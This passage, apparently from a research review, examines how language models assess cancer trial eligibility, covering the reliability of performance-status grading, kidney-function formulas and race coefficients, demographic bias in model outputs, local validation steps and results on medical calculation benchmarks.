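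Other studies have found agreement ranging from poor to good. *The Functionality Assessment Flowchart (FAF)* reports plain kappa and weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. In *Performance status score*, Blagden, Charman and colleagues (2003) compared lung cancer patients' own grades with their oncologists'. *Patient reported outcomes can improve performance status assessment* cites a similar comparison that included nurses. For *How do clinicians rate patient's performance status using the ECOG performance scale?*, Datta, Ghosal and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians at a cancer hospital in Kolkata to grade written cases.

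| Study | Raters | Patients | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sørensen and colleagues | Three oncologists | 100 | 0.44 | Not given |
| *The Functionality Assessment Flowchart (FAF)* | Pairs of observers | 79 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Blagden and colleagues | Patient and oncologist | 98 | Not given | 0.45 |
| Study cited in *Patient reported outcomes can improve performance status assessment* | Oncologists, nurses and patients | 206 | Not given | 0.53 to 0.63 |
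| Datta and colleagues | 72 doctors and nurses | 12 written cases | 0.17 | Not given |

Datta and colleagues also cite a study in which two oncologists reached a kappa of 0.91 on 209 patients. Part of the spread in kappa comes from the choice of statistic, since weighting alone raises the value in the second row from 0.56 to 0.76. The mix of patients also matters, since observers often agree more when most patients function well, according to the review *Moving beyond Karnofsky and ECOG Performance Status Assessments with New Technologies*.

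The Kolkata result is the most relevant to a model because the clinicians had only a written description of each patient. Even with the ECOG scale in front of them, only 19.4% to 56.9% of them, depending on the case, chose the grade that three expert oncologists had agreed on. Agreement was low partly because the team concentrated on the grades that are hardest to tell apart (1, 2 and 3). One trainee said in an interview that they record a borderline 1 or 2 as a 2 to be on the safe side, which would exclude every such patient from a trial with a limit of 0–1.

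Datta and colleagues also found that clinicians gave better grades to patients with socially desirable qualities, and suggest that goodwill may affect how clinicians judge them. But these patients included a footballer and an active man who looks after his grandchildren, so they may simply have been fitter.

### Searching for the words

If a note states the grade, a simple search will usually find it. Lin, Singer-van den Hout and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical text mining of the performance status and progression-free survival*, searched the Dutch records of 328 lung cancer patients for "ps", "who" or "ecog" followed by a number. The search found a grade near the start of treatment for 196 patients, and 189 of these matched the grade researchers had collected by hand. It missed phrasings such as "PS is 2". In six of the seven mismatches, the search had found a grade from another date, and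 the patient's condition had clearly changed since then.

The bigger problem was that 126 patients, more than a third of the total, had no grade recorded near the start of treatment. For these patients, a screening system must either answer "not enough information" or infer the grade from something else.

*Harnessing explainable artificial intelligence for patient-to-clinical-trial matching* (Ghosh, Abushukair and colleagues, 2024) fills this gap by assigning grades to descriptive phrases. Its system matches patients to phase I cancer trials, which usually limit ECOG grade to 0–1 and occasionally to 0–2. The system uses hand-written rules instead of a language model, so it is an example of pure wording matching. It searches for "ECOG" and takes the number next to it. It also counts "active", "doing well" and "in good health" as grades 0–1, and "fatigued", "limited activity", "wheelchair bound"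 and "bed bound" as grades 2–4.

The team tested the system on 72 pairs, made from 12 modified patient records and six trial protocols. It agreed with a physician on 77.8% of them, but this figure combines four criteria, with no separate score for performance status. The system matched one patient with a performance status of 2 to a trial with a limit of 0–1. It reported the mismatch, so the word search was not at fault, but it accepted the patient anyway because it accepted anyone who met more than half of a trial's criteria.

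Two invented patients show where the word lists themselves go wrong:

- An accountant has used a wheelchair since childhood. He works full time, and his cancer causes no symptoms. He is as active as he was before the illness, so grade 0 is the sensible choice, but "wheelchair bound" puts him in grades 2–4.
- A man is "doing well" on a new drug, meaning that his tumour is shrinking. He needs help with washing and spends most of the day in bed, which is grade 3. The phrase puts him in grades 0–1.

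The word "wheelchair" can also be the right clue. One consultant in Kolkata complained that junior doctors write "PS 1" for patients with few cancer symptoms and ignore that they arrive in a wheelchair. The score depends on whether the illness put them there and what they can still do, and you can't tell either from the word alone.

A model that learns from examples can pick up the same associations without anyone listing them. In *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024) trained a text classifier to sort American cancer patients' notes into low and high ECOG grades, and it reached an AUC of 0.93. They suspect that this result is driven by two-word phrases, such as "normal activity" and "feeling good" for low grades and "bedridden" and "cannot carry" for high ones. They did not test this, for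 example with notes in which the phrases contradict the patient's real function.

### A condition score inferred from notes

In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 4 Scout judge patients' physical condition from doctors' notes. Doctors at a hospital in Essen, Germany, had written the notes before treatment, for 2,708 patients with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer. The model rated each patient from 0 to 100, without any training on the task.

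The hospital had also stored an ECOG grade in a separate field for some patients. A good condition score should be high when the grade is low. The two were only loosely correlated in that direction, at −0.36 for 1,657 lung cancer patients and −0.42 for 195 colon cancer patients, so the score accounted for about 13% and 18% of the variation in grades.

Disagreement between clinicians can't explain most of this gap. If the errors in a clinician's grade are random, even a perfect score can't correlate with that grade more strongly than the square root of the correlation between two clinicians' grades. If clinicians' grades correlated at only 0.5, that limit would still be about 0.71, and *The Functionality Assessment Flowchart (FAF)* found a correlation of 0.89 between them. More likely, the notes left out facts that the clinician knew, came from another day, or led the model to rate general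 health instead of daily function. The paper that tested the model also describes no step that removed stated grades from the notes, so the model may have copied some of them.

Higher scores did predict a lower risk of death in both cancers, with hazard ratios of 0.82 (lung) and 0.79 (colon), where a ratio below 1 means a lower risk. The score remained a significant predictor after the team adjusted for other factors. When they split the lung cancer patients at the median score for their stage, survival differed significantly in stages II to IV but not in stage I.

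This is good evidence that the score contains useful medical information, but weak evidence that it measures performance status. In the study by Blagden and colleagues, patients' own grades and their oncologists' grades agreed only moderately, yet both predicted survival, the oncologists' only slightly better. The names of the model's labels can also mislead. After adjustment, lung cancer patients it had labelled "high-risk" had a lower risk of death than the others (hazard ratio 0.71).

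Kiermeyer and colleagues do not break down the score's agreement with ECOG grades by age or sex, so the score could fit the grades better for some groups than for others. They report stable results across subgroups only for how accurately the model extracted seven yes-or-no facts, such as pain and impaired mobility, and for how well the full survival model ranked patients. They checked the extracted facts against experts' readings for 50 patients per cancer.

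### Stated facts and judgements in radiology reports

Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026) compared extraction and judgement on the same documents in another cancer task. Their study, *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, tested five open models on 300 German radiology reports from a hospital in Basel. The models had to determine whether the cancer had spread to each part of the body, which reports usually state, and whether the tumour had responded to treatment, which often takes interpretation. Two people coded every report, and a senior oncologist settled their disagreements to produce the reference answers.

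| Task | Agreement between coders | Human accuracy | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases at each site | 96.6% (kappa 0.77) | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Response to treatment | 76.2% (kappa 0.68) | 86.0% | 78.3% |

The team decided in advance to count a model as matching humans if it was convincingly less than five percentage points worse. All five models met this standard for metastases, but none did for treatment response. The best model's accuracy fell to 58.6% when the disease was stable, compared with 74.1% for the human coders.

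The accuracy figures overstate the contrast. Only 193 of the 2,634 metastasis items were positive, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right 92.7% of the time. On F1, which does not reward this strategy, humans scored 89.1% and the best model 82.7%.

Errors in the reference answers may also explain part of the shortfall in judging response. Two senior oncologists reviewed the 64 reports on which the best model disagreed with the reference, without knowing which answer was which. They overturned the reference in 14 cases, and with those corrections the model matched humans. The original comparison had favoured the coders, because any answer they agreed on became the reference, even if it was wrong. But the review favoured the model, because it didn't cover reports on which the model and the reference agreed and might both have been wrong.

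The same could happen with performance status. A model may find a written grade such as "ECOG 1" almost perfectly and still misjudge the grade from a description of a patient's day, so a test that mixes the two kinds of note would overstate how well the model infers the grade. The models in Basel date from December 2024 to August 2025, and the team expects larger commercial models to do better.

### A proposed test of function

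The following proposed experiment adapts the kidney tests to performance status, which has no formula. It would test whether one direction in a model's hidden states orders patients by how well they function, and whether the model uses that order to reach its verdicts.

1. List the facts for each invented patient: whether they can work, whether they can look after themselves, and how much of the day they spend in bed.
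2. Turn the facts into notes that never mention a grade or quote the scale. Vary the activities, so that some notes describe gardening and others describe stairs, prayer or shopping.
3. Add misleading words to half of the notes at each level of function, such as "doing well" for patients in bed and "fatigued" for patients at work.
4. Ask several clinicians to grade each note separately, and keep all their answers.
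5. Ask the model for a verdict on every note, once with a limit of 0–1 and once with a limit of 0–2.

Four example notes show how the verdicts should differ. The last column applies the word lists from the 2024 phase I system.

| Note | Intended grade | Limit of 0–1 | Limit of 0–2 | Word lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wheelchair bound since childhood. Works full time, no symptoms from the tumour." | 0 | Meets | Meets | Fails 0–1, cannot decide 0–2 |
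| "Fatigued and has given up running, but is back at his desk job." | 1 | Meets | Meets | Fails 0–1, cannot decide 0–2 |
| "Too weak for any job now. Shops, cooks and naps for an hour after lunch." | 2 | Fails | Meets | No grade found |
| "Doing well on the new drug. Needs help washing, in bed from breakfast until evening." | 3 | Fails | Fails | Meets both |

The third patient is the most useful because she is the only one whose verdict depends on the limit. A direction that represents function should place her between the second and fourth patients under both limits, while one that represents the verdict should group her with the fourth patient when the limit is 0–1 and with the second when it is 0–2.

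To test whether the model uses the direction, the experimenter can change the fourth patient's position along it to match the third patient's. If it does, his verdict should switch to "meets" when his prompt gives a limit of 0–2 and stay at "fails" when the limit is 0–1. The third patient's prompt should contain the other limit each time, so that copying her verdict would give the wrong answer.

The direction might instead track how ill the patient sounds. The test therefore needs fit patients with advanced cancer and frail ones with early cancer, as well as a word-count classifier for comparison, like the one in the study of evidence grades. It should also separate performance status from the ability to walk. *Automated extraction of functional biomarkers of verbal and ambulatory ability* had GPT models read clinical notes and answer "Can the individual walk without aid?" A model should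 answer "no" for the accountant in the wheelchair and still accept him for the trial.

### When the reference label is uncertain

Agreement with a single clinician is a poor measure of whether a model has the right grade. If each patient has a correct grade and each oncologist independently finds it 75% of the time, two oncologists would agree on slightly more than 56% of patients, close to the 58% in Copenhagen. A model that always found the correct grade would agree with either oncologist only 75% of the time. A model that had learned one oncologist's habits, such as rounding a borderline 1 up to 2, could agree with that oncologist more often despite making more errors.

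Averaging several clinicians' grades reduces random errors, but not errors the clinicians share. Datta and colleagues report that clinicians gave women worse grades than men, although the coefficient in their table seems to indicate the opposite. If clinicians do share such a bias, a model that reproduces it will look accurate however many clinicians' grades are averaged.

Some model errors are detectable without knowing the patient's exact grade. If a note changes from "up all day" to "in bed most of the day" and nothing else changes, the patient's function has got worse, so a model that then moves the patient towards eligibility has made a mistake. Paraphrase tests don't depend on the exact grade either, so both checks would work even for patients whose grade clinicians dispute.

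The experimenter can score the model's accuracy only on patients whom nearly all the clinicians place on the same side of the limit, and can report the rest separately. If six of ten clinicians choose grade 1 and four choose grade 2, neither verdict counts as an error under a limit of 0–1. It is better to pass such a patient's note to the trial's doctor, who can ask the patient what they did yesterday.

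## What changes with a different patient population

A screening system that works well at one hospital can do worse at another. The records may use different words, the patients themselves may differ, or a kidney formula may fit the new patients less well. Such differences in documentation, patients or measurement are called population shifts. They can occur together, but they cause different errors.

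### Words, patients and formulas

The wording of patient records changes with local habits, even if the patients are equally fit. One hospital's clinic form may have a box for the ECOG grade, while doctors at another describe how the patient is coping at home. Records from another country may also use a different language and different units.

The new hospital may treat people who are older, weigh less or have more illnesses, even if its doctors write in the same style. The formula for creatinine clearance is less accurate for patients who make unusually little or much creatinine for their age, sex and weight. For these patients, a model can calculate the clearance correctly and still give a misleading estimate of kidney function.

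The table shows how vulnerable each of the four routes to a verdict should be to a change in patient population. It is a proposed analysis, not a published result.

| Route to the verdict | Words change | Patients change | Formula fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording match | High risk, because familiar terms disappear | Some risk, because the same term may go with different kidney function | No direct effect, because it uses no formula |
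| Cue combination | Some risk of misreading the facts | High risk, because the weights suited the old patients | Similar errors, because the cues also ignore muscle |
| Exact quantity in hidden states | Some risk of misreading facts or units | Low risk, except near the limit | Fully exposed, and staff cannot see the number |
| Exact quantity in text or from a tool | Some risk of misreading facts or units | Low risk, except near the limit | Fully exposed, but staff can check the number |

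Cue combination can fail when the patient population changes. Suppose the criterion is a Cockcroft-Gault clearance of at least 50 mL/min, and a model rejects anyone with a creatinine above 1.2 mg/dL and accepts everyone else. For 70-year-old women who weigh 75 kg, a clearance of 50 corresponds to a creatinine of 1.24, so the model is almost always right. For women of the same age who weigh 50 kg, it corresponds to a creatinine of 0.83. The model would wrongly accept every such woman with a creatinine between 0.83 and 1.2, including one with a creatinine of 1.1 and a clearance of only 38 mL/min.

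### Two hospitals with different notes

Two invented hospitals, Northside and Southside, show what a change of words can do on its own. Both use a wording matcher for an ECOG criterion. It is right for 95% of patients when the note states the grade and for 60% when the note only describes what the patient can do:

accuracy = share of notes that state the grade × 95% + share that only describe it × 60%

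Northside's doctors state the grade in 90% of notes, so the matcher's accuracy there is 85.5% + 6%, or 91.5%. Southside's doctors state it in 40% of notes, so the matcher's accuracy there is 38% + 36%, or 74%. The second row of the table shows a model that infers the grade from the description.

| Invented system | Grade stated | Grade only described | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
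| Wording matcher | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 74% |
| Model that infers the grade | 88% | 86% | 87.8% | 86.8% |

Northside would sensibly choose the matcher, which is 3.7 points better there. If Southside copied that choice, it would lose 12.8 points.

Southside could have predicted the 74% by counting how many of its own notes state the grade, but only if Northside had published the 95% and the 60% separately. The prediction also assumes that the matcher does equally well on each kind of note at both hospitals. Southside's descriptions might be vaguer than Northside's, or closer to patients' own language, which lowered one model's score by 10 points in the NLI4PR tests.

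Northside would also struggle to measure the 60%. A random sample of 200 notes would contain about 20 without a stated grade. If the matcher got 12 of those right, its true accuracy on such notes could be from about 39% to 78%. Northside would need to search for more of these notes to get a more precise estimate.

A difference this large between hospitals is plausible, given how many patients in the Dutch lung cancer records had no stated grade.

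### When a correct calculation misleads

Neither Cockcroft-Gault nor CKD-EPI includes muscle mass, so both tend to overestimate how well the kidneys filter in patients who have lost muscle.

Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues (2025) review the size of this error in *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer*. In the Onco-GFR study, researchers compared estimated filtration with directly measured filtration in 1,200 people with solid tumours. For patients with a body mass index below 20, the CKD-EPI creatinine equation typically overestimated filtration by 16.8 mL/min/1.73 m². A patient in that group with an estimate of 60 and the typical error would have a true filtration rate of about 43.

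Cystatin C, a protein that all cells with a nucleus make, can also be used to estimate filtration. Muscle and diet do not affect its level, and in the same thin patients it overestimated filtration by only 1.4. An equation that used both markers was off by 8.9. But in patients with a body mass index above 30, cystatin C underestimated filtration by 6.9, while the combined equation underestimated it by only 1.1.

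Low weight is an unreliable sign of low muscle. The review describes a study of 545 adults with cancer in which CT scans showed low muscle mass in 58.7%. Of the 136 patients with high body fat, 60 also had low muscle mass. A model given only age, sex, weight and creatinine cannot identify those 60.

Critically ill patients can also lose muscle quickly, at about 2% per day in their first week in hospital, according to *Top ten tips to manage patients after acute kidney injury*. In one study it cites, such patients had an average eGFR of 92 by creatinine when they left hospital, but 68 by cystatin C. A system tested on outpatients could therefore calculate eGFR from creatinine perfectly and still accept many people with poor kidney function when staff use it on patients leaving intensive care.

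Cystatin C has its own sources of error. *Medication-Related Adverse Events and Discordancies* lists acute inflammation, obesity, thyroid disease and steroid treatment as causes of a raised level, which makes the kidneys look worse than they are. Two real patients from Costa e Silva and colleagues' review, neither with low muscle mass, show the effect on eligibility. All figures are in mL/min/1.73 m². A common minimum for the cancer drug cisplatin is 60.

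| Method | Man, 68, body mass index 23.8 | Man, 77, body mass index 39.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | 67 | 61 |
| Creatinine equation | 73 | 57 |
| Cystatin C equation | 59 | 46 |
| Both markers | 68 | 53 |

Both men qualify by direct measurement. The younger man fails only on cystatin C, and the older man fails on all three estimates.

The direction of Cockcroft-Gault's error also depends on the patients. In the Onco-GFR study, it overestimated filtration by 8.1 on average, and 24.9% of its estimates were off by more than 30%. But Karol, Paredes and colleagues (2024) write in *Heterogeneity in Methods of Estimating Kidney Function for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility* that it is known to underestimate kidney function in patients with cancer. Costa e Silva and colleagues give examples of both errors. One patient with bladder cancer would have missed out on cisplatin because the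 formula's estimate was too low. Another patient, an elderly man with little muscle, received 46% more carboplatin than the dose based on his measured filtration and had serious side effects.

### The choice of formula changes who qualifies

Karol and colleagues examined the kidney criteria of 231 phase 3 cancer trials that finished between 2013 and 2023. Cockcroft-Gault was the most common formula (139 of 197 trials, 70.6%). Another 35 of the 231 trials (15.1%) relied on creatinine alone, although professional societies advise against this. A creatinine cutoff correctly determines whether a patient meets the kidney criteria in those trials, so a model that does not use age or weight would score well on them and then fail on a trial that uses Cockcroft-Gault.

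Professional guidance has moved away from both methods. Costa e Silva and colleagues summarise the 2024 guideline from KDIGO, an international kidney organisation, which recommends validated equations that do not use race, and adding cystatin C when creatinine is less accurate and the result affects a decision. Cockcroft-Gault does not meet KDIGO's standard for a validated equation. The American Society of Onco-Nephrology, which reviewed 39 studies of patients with cancer, also favours equations that use both creatinine and cystatin C. For drugs such as cisplatin and carboplatin, KDIGO supports measuring kidney filtration directly.

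A screening system still has to follow the protocol. If the protocol names no formula, a patient's eligibility may depend on the laboratory's equation, which can vary by country. In September 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that laboratories in the United States stop using race in their equations (Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues, 2022, *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*). The European federation of clinical laboratories has kept the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, but without separate values for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes.

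Patient A, the 74-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, has an eGFR of 53 by the 2021 equation and about 49 by the 2009 equation without its race multiplier. If a trial requires an eGFR of at least 50, she would qualify with an American laboratory's result but be excluded with a European laboratory's result from the same blood sample. If she is Black, the 2009 equation with the multiplier would have given her an eGFR of about 57.

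Removing race from the equation can therefore also change who gets into a trial. Costa e Silva and colleagues describe a study by Casal and colleagues of 340 Black patients who had joined early cancer trials. Across ten drugs, removing the race multiplier from the 2009 equation raised the number who were ineligible or needed a different dose by 61% to 163%. A later analysis by the same group found that the odds of being ineligible for cisplatin were 48% higher for Black patients and 27% lower for everyone else with the 2021 equation than with the original 2009 one.

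These studies had no direct measurements, so they can't show which verdicts were right. The effect also depends on the drugs. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found little change in dosing or eligibility for diabetes drugs among 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones.

Adding cystatin C seems to reduce the difference between groups. In the meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, equations with both markers overestimated filtration by an average of 1.8 in both Black and non-Black participants. The figure for Black participants is much less certain, with a confidence interval from an overestimate of 6.1 to an underestimate of 2.6.

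Evidence from one country may not apply in another either. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that the Black participants whose data were used to develop CKD-EPI's race-free equations were African Americans, while those used for the European equations lived in France, Ivory Coast and Congo.

A limit on kidney function can exclude a large share of patients even when everyone agrees on the formula. *What Is Ailing Oncology Clinical Trials?* cites an analysis of more than 12,000 Kaiser Permanente patients in northern California with breast, lung, bladder or colon cancer. A minimum GFR of 60 mL/min would have excluded 20% to 45% of them, and the effect was greatest in bladder cancer. Where so many patients are near or below the limit, a small difference between formulas can change many eligibility decisions.

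Models can add their own errors. Han and colleagues recovered race multipliers from GPT-4's and Claude's answers, and these would be wrong under any criterion that names the 2021 equation.

### Does trial matching work equally well for everybody?

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports a language model's eligibility errors separately by patients' race, sex, age or language, or by hospital. Such a study may exist, but researchers do not seem to report these figures routinely. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 31 matching studies and call for tests across diverse patient groups, but they report no results for such groups.

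The closest evidence comes from FairPM, a patient-matching system described in the review *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*. Its developers included race and gender in the model to correct for them, which greatly reduced the gaps between groups in demographic parity and equal opportunity but slightly reduced accuracy. Demographic parity compares how often the system accepts people from each group, while equal opportunity compares how often it accepts those in each group who truly qualify. Equal opportunity is the better measure for a kidney criterion, because kidney function declines with age and a correct system will accept older people less often than younger ones.

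Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, used OpenAI's o1 to judge 485 patients from 30 American research sites against the criteria of 36 trials. Accuracy was 93% on a public set of 288 patients with diabetes and 87% on the records from the 30 sites. The researchers had the data to compare hospitals, but they broke the 87% down by type of criterion, not by site or patient group. Five sites supplied 86% of the judgements, so the overall figure is weak evidence of accuracy at the other 25.

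The drop from 93% to 87% doesn't isolate the effect of the new patient population, because the criteria and the labelling method also changed, and the model could use all of a patient's notes in the public set but only the most relevant pages of the real records. More than 80% of the errors on the real records involved patients the model had classified as ineligible. When it marked a patient as meeting an exclusion criterion, the reviewers agreed only 59% of the time. The team suspects that research staff hesitate to exclude anybody without looking further, so some of these apparent errors may reflect the reviewers' caution.

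Other medical tasks offer indirect evidence. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Llama 3.3-70B classified symptoms in clinical notes with a precision of 0.95 for both men and women. A much smaller Llama model had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients, but several groups were too small for firm conclusions. In *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*, GPT-4o was about equally accurate for both sexes. Its F1 fell to 0.82 for patients aged 90 and over, but there were only ten of them and the confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 1.

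Studies that change a patient's details and watch for a different answer need a baseline for how often the answer changes when only the wording does. In *Compared to What?* (2026), swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, while a harmless paraphrase of one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. Most of the apparent gender effect was therefore probably general sensitivity to wording.

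*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency triage, found a larger difference. Gemini 3 Flash changed its decision in 11.7% of gender swaps, compared with 0.4% of reruns of the same prompt. Rerunning a prompt is an easier baseline than rewording it, so these figures may overstate the effect of gender. Removing the patient's name, age and gender cut the changes to 0.5%, largely because the two versions were then almost identical. Removing these details would not work for creatinine clearance, because the formula uses age and sex.

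### Sex and race in a model's hidden states

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for representations of the patient's gender and race inside one open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct. They asked it to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease, and for multiple sclerosis it described women 94% of the time. They then used activation patching, copying the activation for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" into the prompt at the name of the disease.

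They patched only the output of the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. Copying the activations unscaled at layer 18 did not change the patient's gender, but doubling their strength made every description male. The text stayed about as fluent. Activations from "prostate cancer" had the same effect, so the model also represents gender when a prompt only implies it. Race was more spread out across layers. Patching one layer had less effect than it did for gender, and patching several neighbouring layers worked better.

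To test whether these representations affect clinical answers, the team took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" with "patient", and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Patching in "female" instead of "male" raised the share judged at risk by 3.5 percentage points, and patching in "Black" instead of "White" raised it by 8.25 points. These increases varied across the four prompts by about 2.2 and 5.8 points, respectively. The paper's sample prompt still contains "woman", so some summaries may have revealed the patient's sex. A second test, of how the model ranked diagnoses, used only one case for gender and one for race.

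This is good evidence that a model can represent gender in a form an experimenter can change, but it comes from one fairly small model. It also doesn't show that every use of sex is a bias, since the Cockcroft-Gault equation includes sex as an input.

A kidney criterion could distinguish proper from improper use of sex and race, because the Cockcroft-Gault formula includes sex but not race. In the proposed test, the criterion requires a clearance of at least 40 mL/min, and the model reads patient A's record with any words that reveal her sex or race removed. Patching in "female" should give a clearance of 37 mL/min and make her fail, while patching in "male" should give 43 and make her pass. Patching in a race should not change the result. If it does, random patches of the same size would show whether race itself caused the change or any disturbance would have.

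### A local check before use

A hospital can find many of these problems by testing the system on its own records before using it. The steps below are a proposal that draws on the studies above.

1. Collect recent records, including patients the system would reject. Add extra patients close to each limit and extra notes that describe a condition without naming it.
2. Have two people decide each verdict without seeing the system's answer. For kidney criteria, calculate the value with the protocol's formula.
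3. Record each patient's sex, age, weight, race where available, language and ward, and whether the note states the term in the criterion.
4. Count wrong exclusions and wrong inclusions separately, for the whole sample and for each group.
5. Change one detail at a time, and compare the effect with that of a harmless paraphrase.

Step 2 matters because a reviewer who sees the system's answer first may accept it without checking. In the study by Callies and colleagues, staff confirmed or corrected answers they could already see.

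The two error rates in step 4 are:

wrong exclusion rate = eligible patients rejected ÷ all eligible patients

wrong inclusion rate = ineligible patients accepted ÷ all ineligible patients

An overall accuracy can hide opposite errors, as this invented example for a clearance criterion shows.

| Group | Eligible | Wrongly excluded | Ineligible | Wrongly included | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
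| Under 55 kg | 40 | 2 (5%) | 60 | 14 (23%) | 84% |
| Over 90 kg | 70 | 14 (20%) | 30 | 2 (7%) | 84% |

Accuracy is the same in both groups, but the system accepts too many light patients and rejects too many heavy ones. We would expect this from a model that uses creatinine but not weight.

Before treatment, trial staff will usually re-examine a patient the system wrongly included, but they may never look at one it wrongly rejected. In the pancreatic cancer study by Claessens and colleagues, two of the three models had a sensitivity of about 83%, so they missed roughly one in six eligible matches, and a hospital that reviews only accepted patients would not notice these misses.

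Even if the system wrongly excludes none of 30 eligible patients from a small group, its true wrong exclusion rate for that group could still be about 10%. A group can also make up a larger share of eligible patients than of all patients. *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial* describes a search at an American health system that serves many poor patients. The search used database queries and manual review, not a language model. Spanish was the main language of 18% of the breast cancer patients but of 44% of the 18 patients the review found eligible.

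For step 5, the hospital can use the method in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which adds a single phrase, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter, to an otherwise unchanged case. That note should not affect a kidney verdict, but changing "woman" to "man" sometimes should, so the hospital needs to recalculate the clearance before counting a changed answer as an error.

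The hospital should test the exact version and settings that it plans to use. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, results varied far more between models and settings than between patients. The same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings. The hospital should also repeat the test when the laboratory changes its eGFR equation, because that change alone can move the eGFR of a patient like A across a limit of 50.

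## Writing the quantity down or calculating it with a tool

A hospital can avoid relying on a hidden calculation by having a language model only copy the inputs from the record, while a program applies the formula and a rule compares the result with the limit. Alternatively, the model can write out the calculation before it gives a verdict. Either way, staff get a number they can check, but that number can still be wrong. If the model gives the verdict, the verdict can also be wrong even when the number is right.

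### Patient A in three steps

Suppose the criterion is again a Cockcroft-Gault clearance of at least 50 mL/min, using actual body weight. The model should extract four facts from patient A's record: her sex (female), age (74 years), weight (52 kg) and serum creatinine (1.1 mg/dL). The program calculates a clearance of 36.8 mL/min from these, and the rule excludes her because this is below 50. Any one of the hypothetical errors below would cause her to be wrongly included.

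| Error | What goes wrong | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37 | Fails |
| Wrong value | The model takes her bilirubin, 0.7 mg/dL, for her creatinine | 58 | Meets |
| Wrong date | The model copies a creatinine of 0.8 from two years ago | 51 | Meets |
| Wrong unit | The record gives her weight as 115 lb, and the program reads 115 kg | 81 | Meets |
| Wrong formula | The program applies the 2021 CKD-EPI equation | 53 | Meets |
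| Missing input | The record has no weight, and the system assumes 75 kg | 53 | Meets |

The arithmetic is right in every row, so a better calculator would not help. Storing the date, the unit and a supporting quotation with each value helps more. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had a program reject any extracted value whose quotation did not appear word for word in the note. The bilirubin and the old creatinine would pass that check because both are in the record, but a person reading the quotations could spot them.

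### Scores on MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench, a public test from 2024, measures extraction and calculation together. A model reads a patient note and must return the result of one of 55 medical calculators, including Cockcroft-Gault. For formulas, any answer within 5% of the reference counts as correct. That tolerance is a poor fit for eligibility. If a trial's cutoff is 50, a model that answers 50.4 for a patient with a clearance of 48 is marked correct, even though its answer puts the patient on the wrong side of the cutoff.

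Many of MedCalc-Bench's original reference answers were wrong. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated audit flagged 279 of 1,047 test items (26.6%) as likely errors. A corrected version, MedCalc-Bench Verified, has 1,100 test items. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, still found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator code. One error gave men a value of 0.7 in the 2021 CKD-EPI equation instead of 0.9, the value of the constant κ for men. Unlike a model's slip on one patient, this error would affect every man the program screens. Patient B's eGFR, for example, would fall from 64 to 47.

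Scores depend heavily on what the model receives besides the note:

| System | Test set | Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | One worked example | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verified | None | 34.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | Verified | None | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | Verified | The formula | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | Verified, 275 items | None | 36.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | Verified, 275 items | The formula | 85.5% |
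| GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-8B | Verified | Generated calculators | 86.7% |

Krohn-Grimberghe lists 34.8% as the best published score for direct prompting on the verified set. But *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 43.9% on MedCalc-Bench across 61 models, many of them small, without tools. Differences in prompts, scoring or test version probably explain why this average is higher than the best score Krohn-Grimberghe lists, so small gaps between studies mean little.

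Supplying the formula has a much larger effect. It raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy by about 30 points, although both GLM models could run Python, so programs may have done some of the arithmetic. Without the formula, common failures were arithmetic errors, using values from the wrong admission and using the wrong version of an equation. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that a strong model with the formula and tools could reach 94.7% to 97.4% accuracy, with faulty or ambiguous items accounting for some of the remainder.

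*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest score in the table, 86.73%. GPT-5.5 used each calculator's published rules to write a reusable program, which it could repair after tests on eight training examples. A small model, Qwen3-8B, extracted the inputs. The system scored 24 points higher than the best one-shot prompt the team tried.

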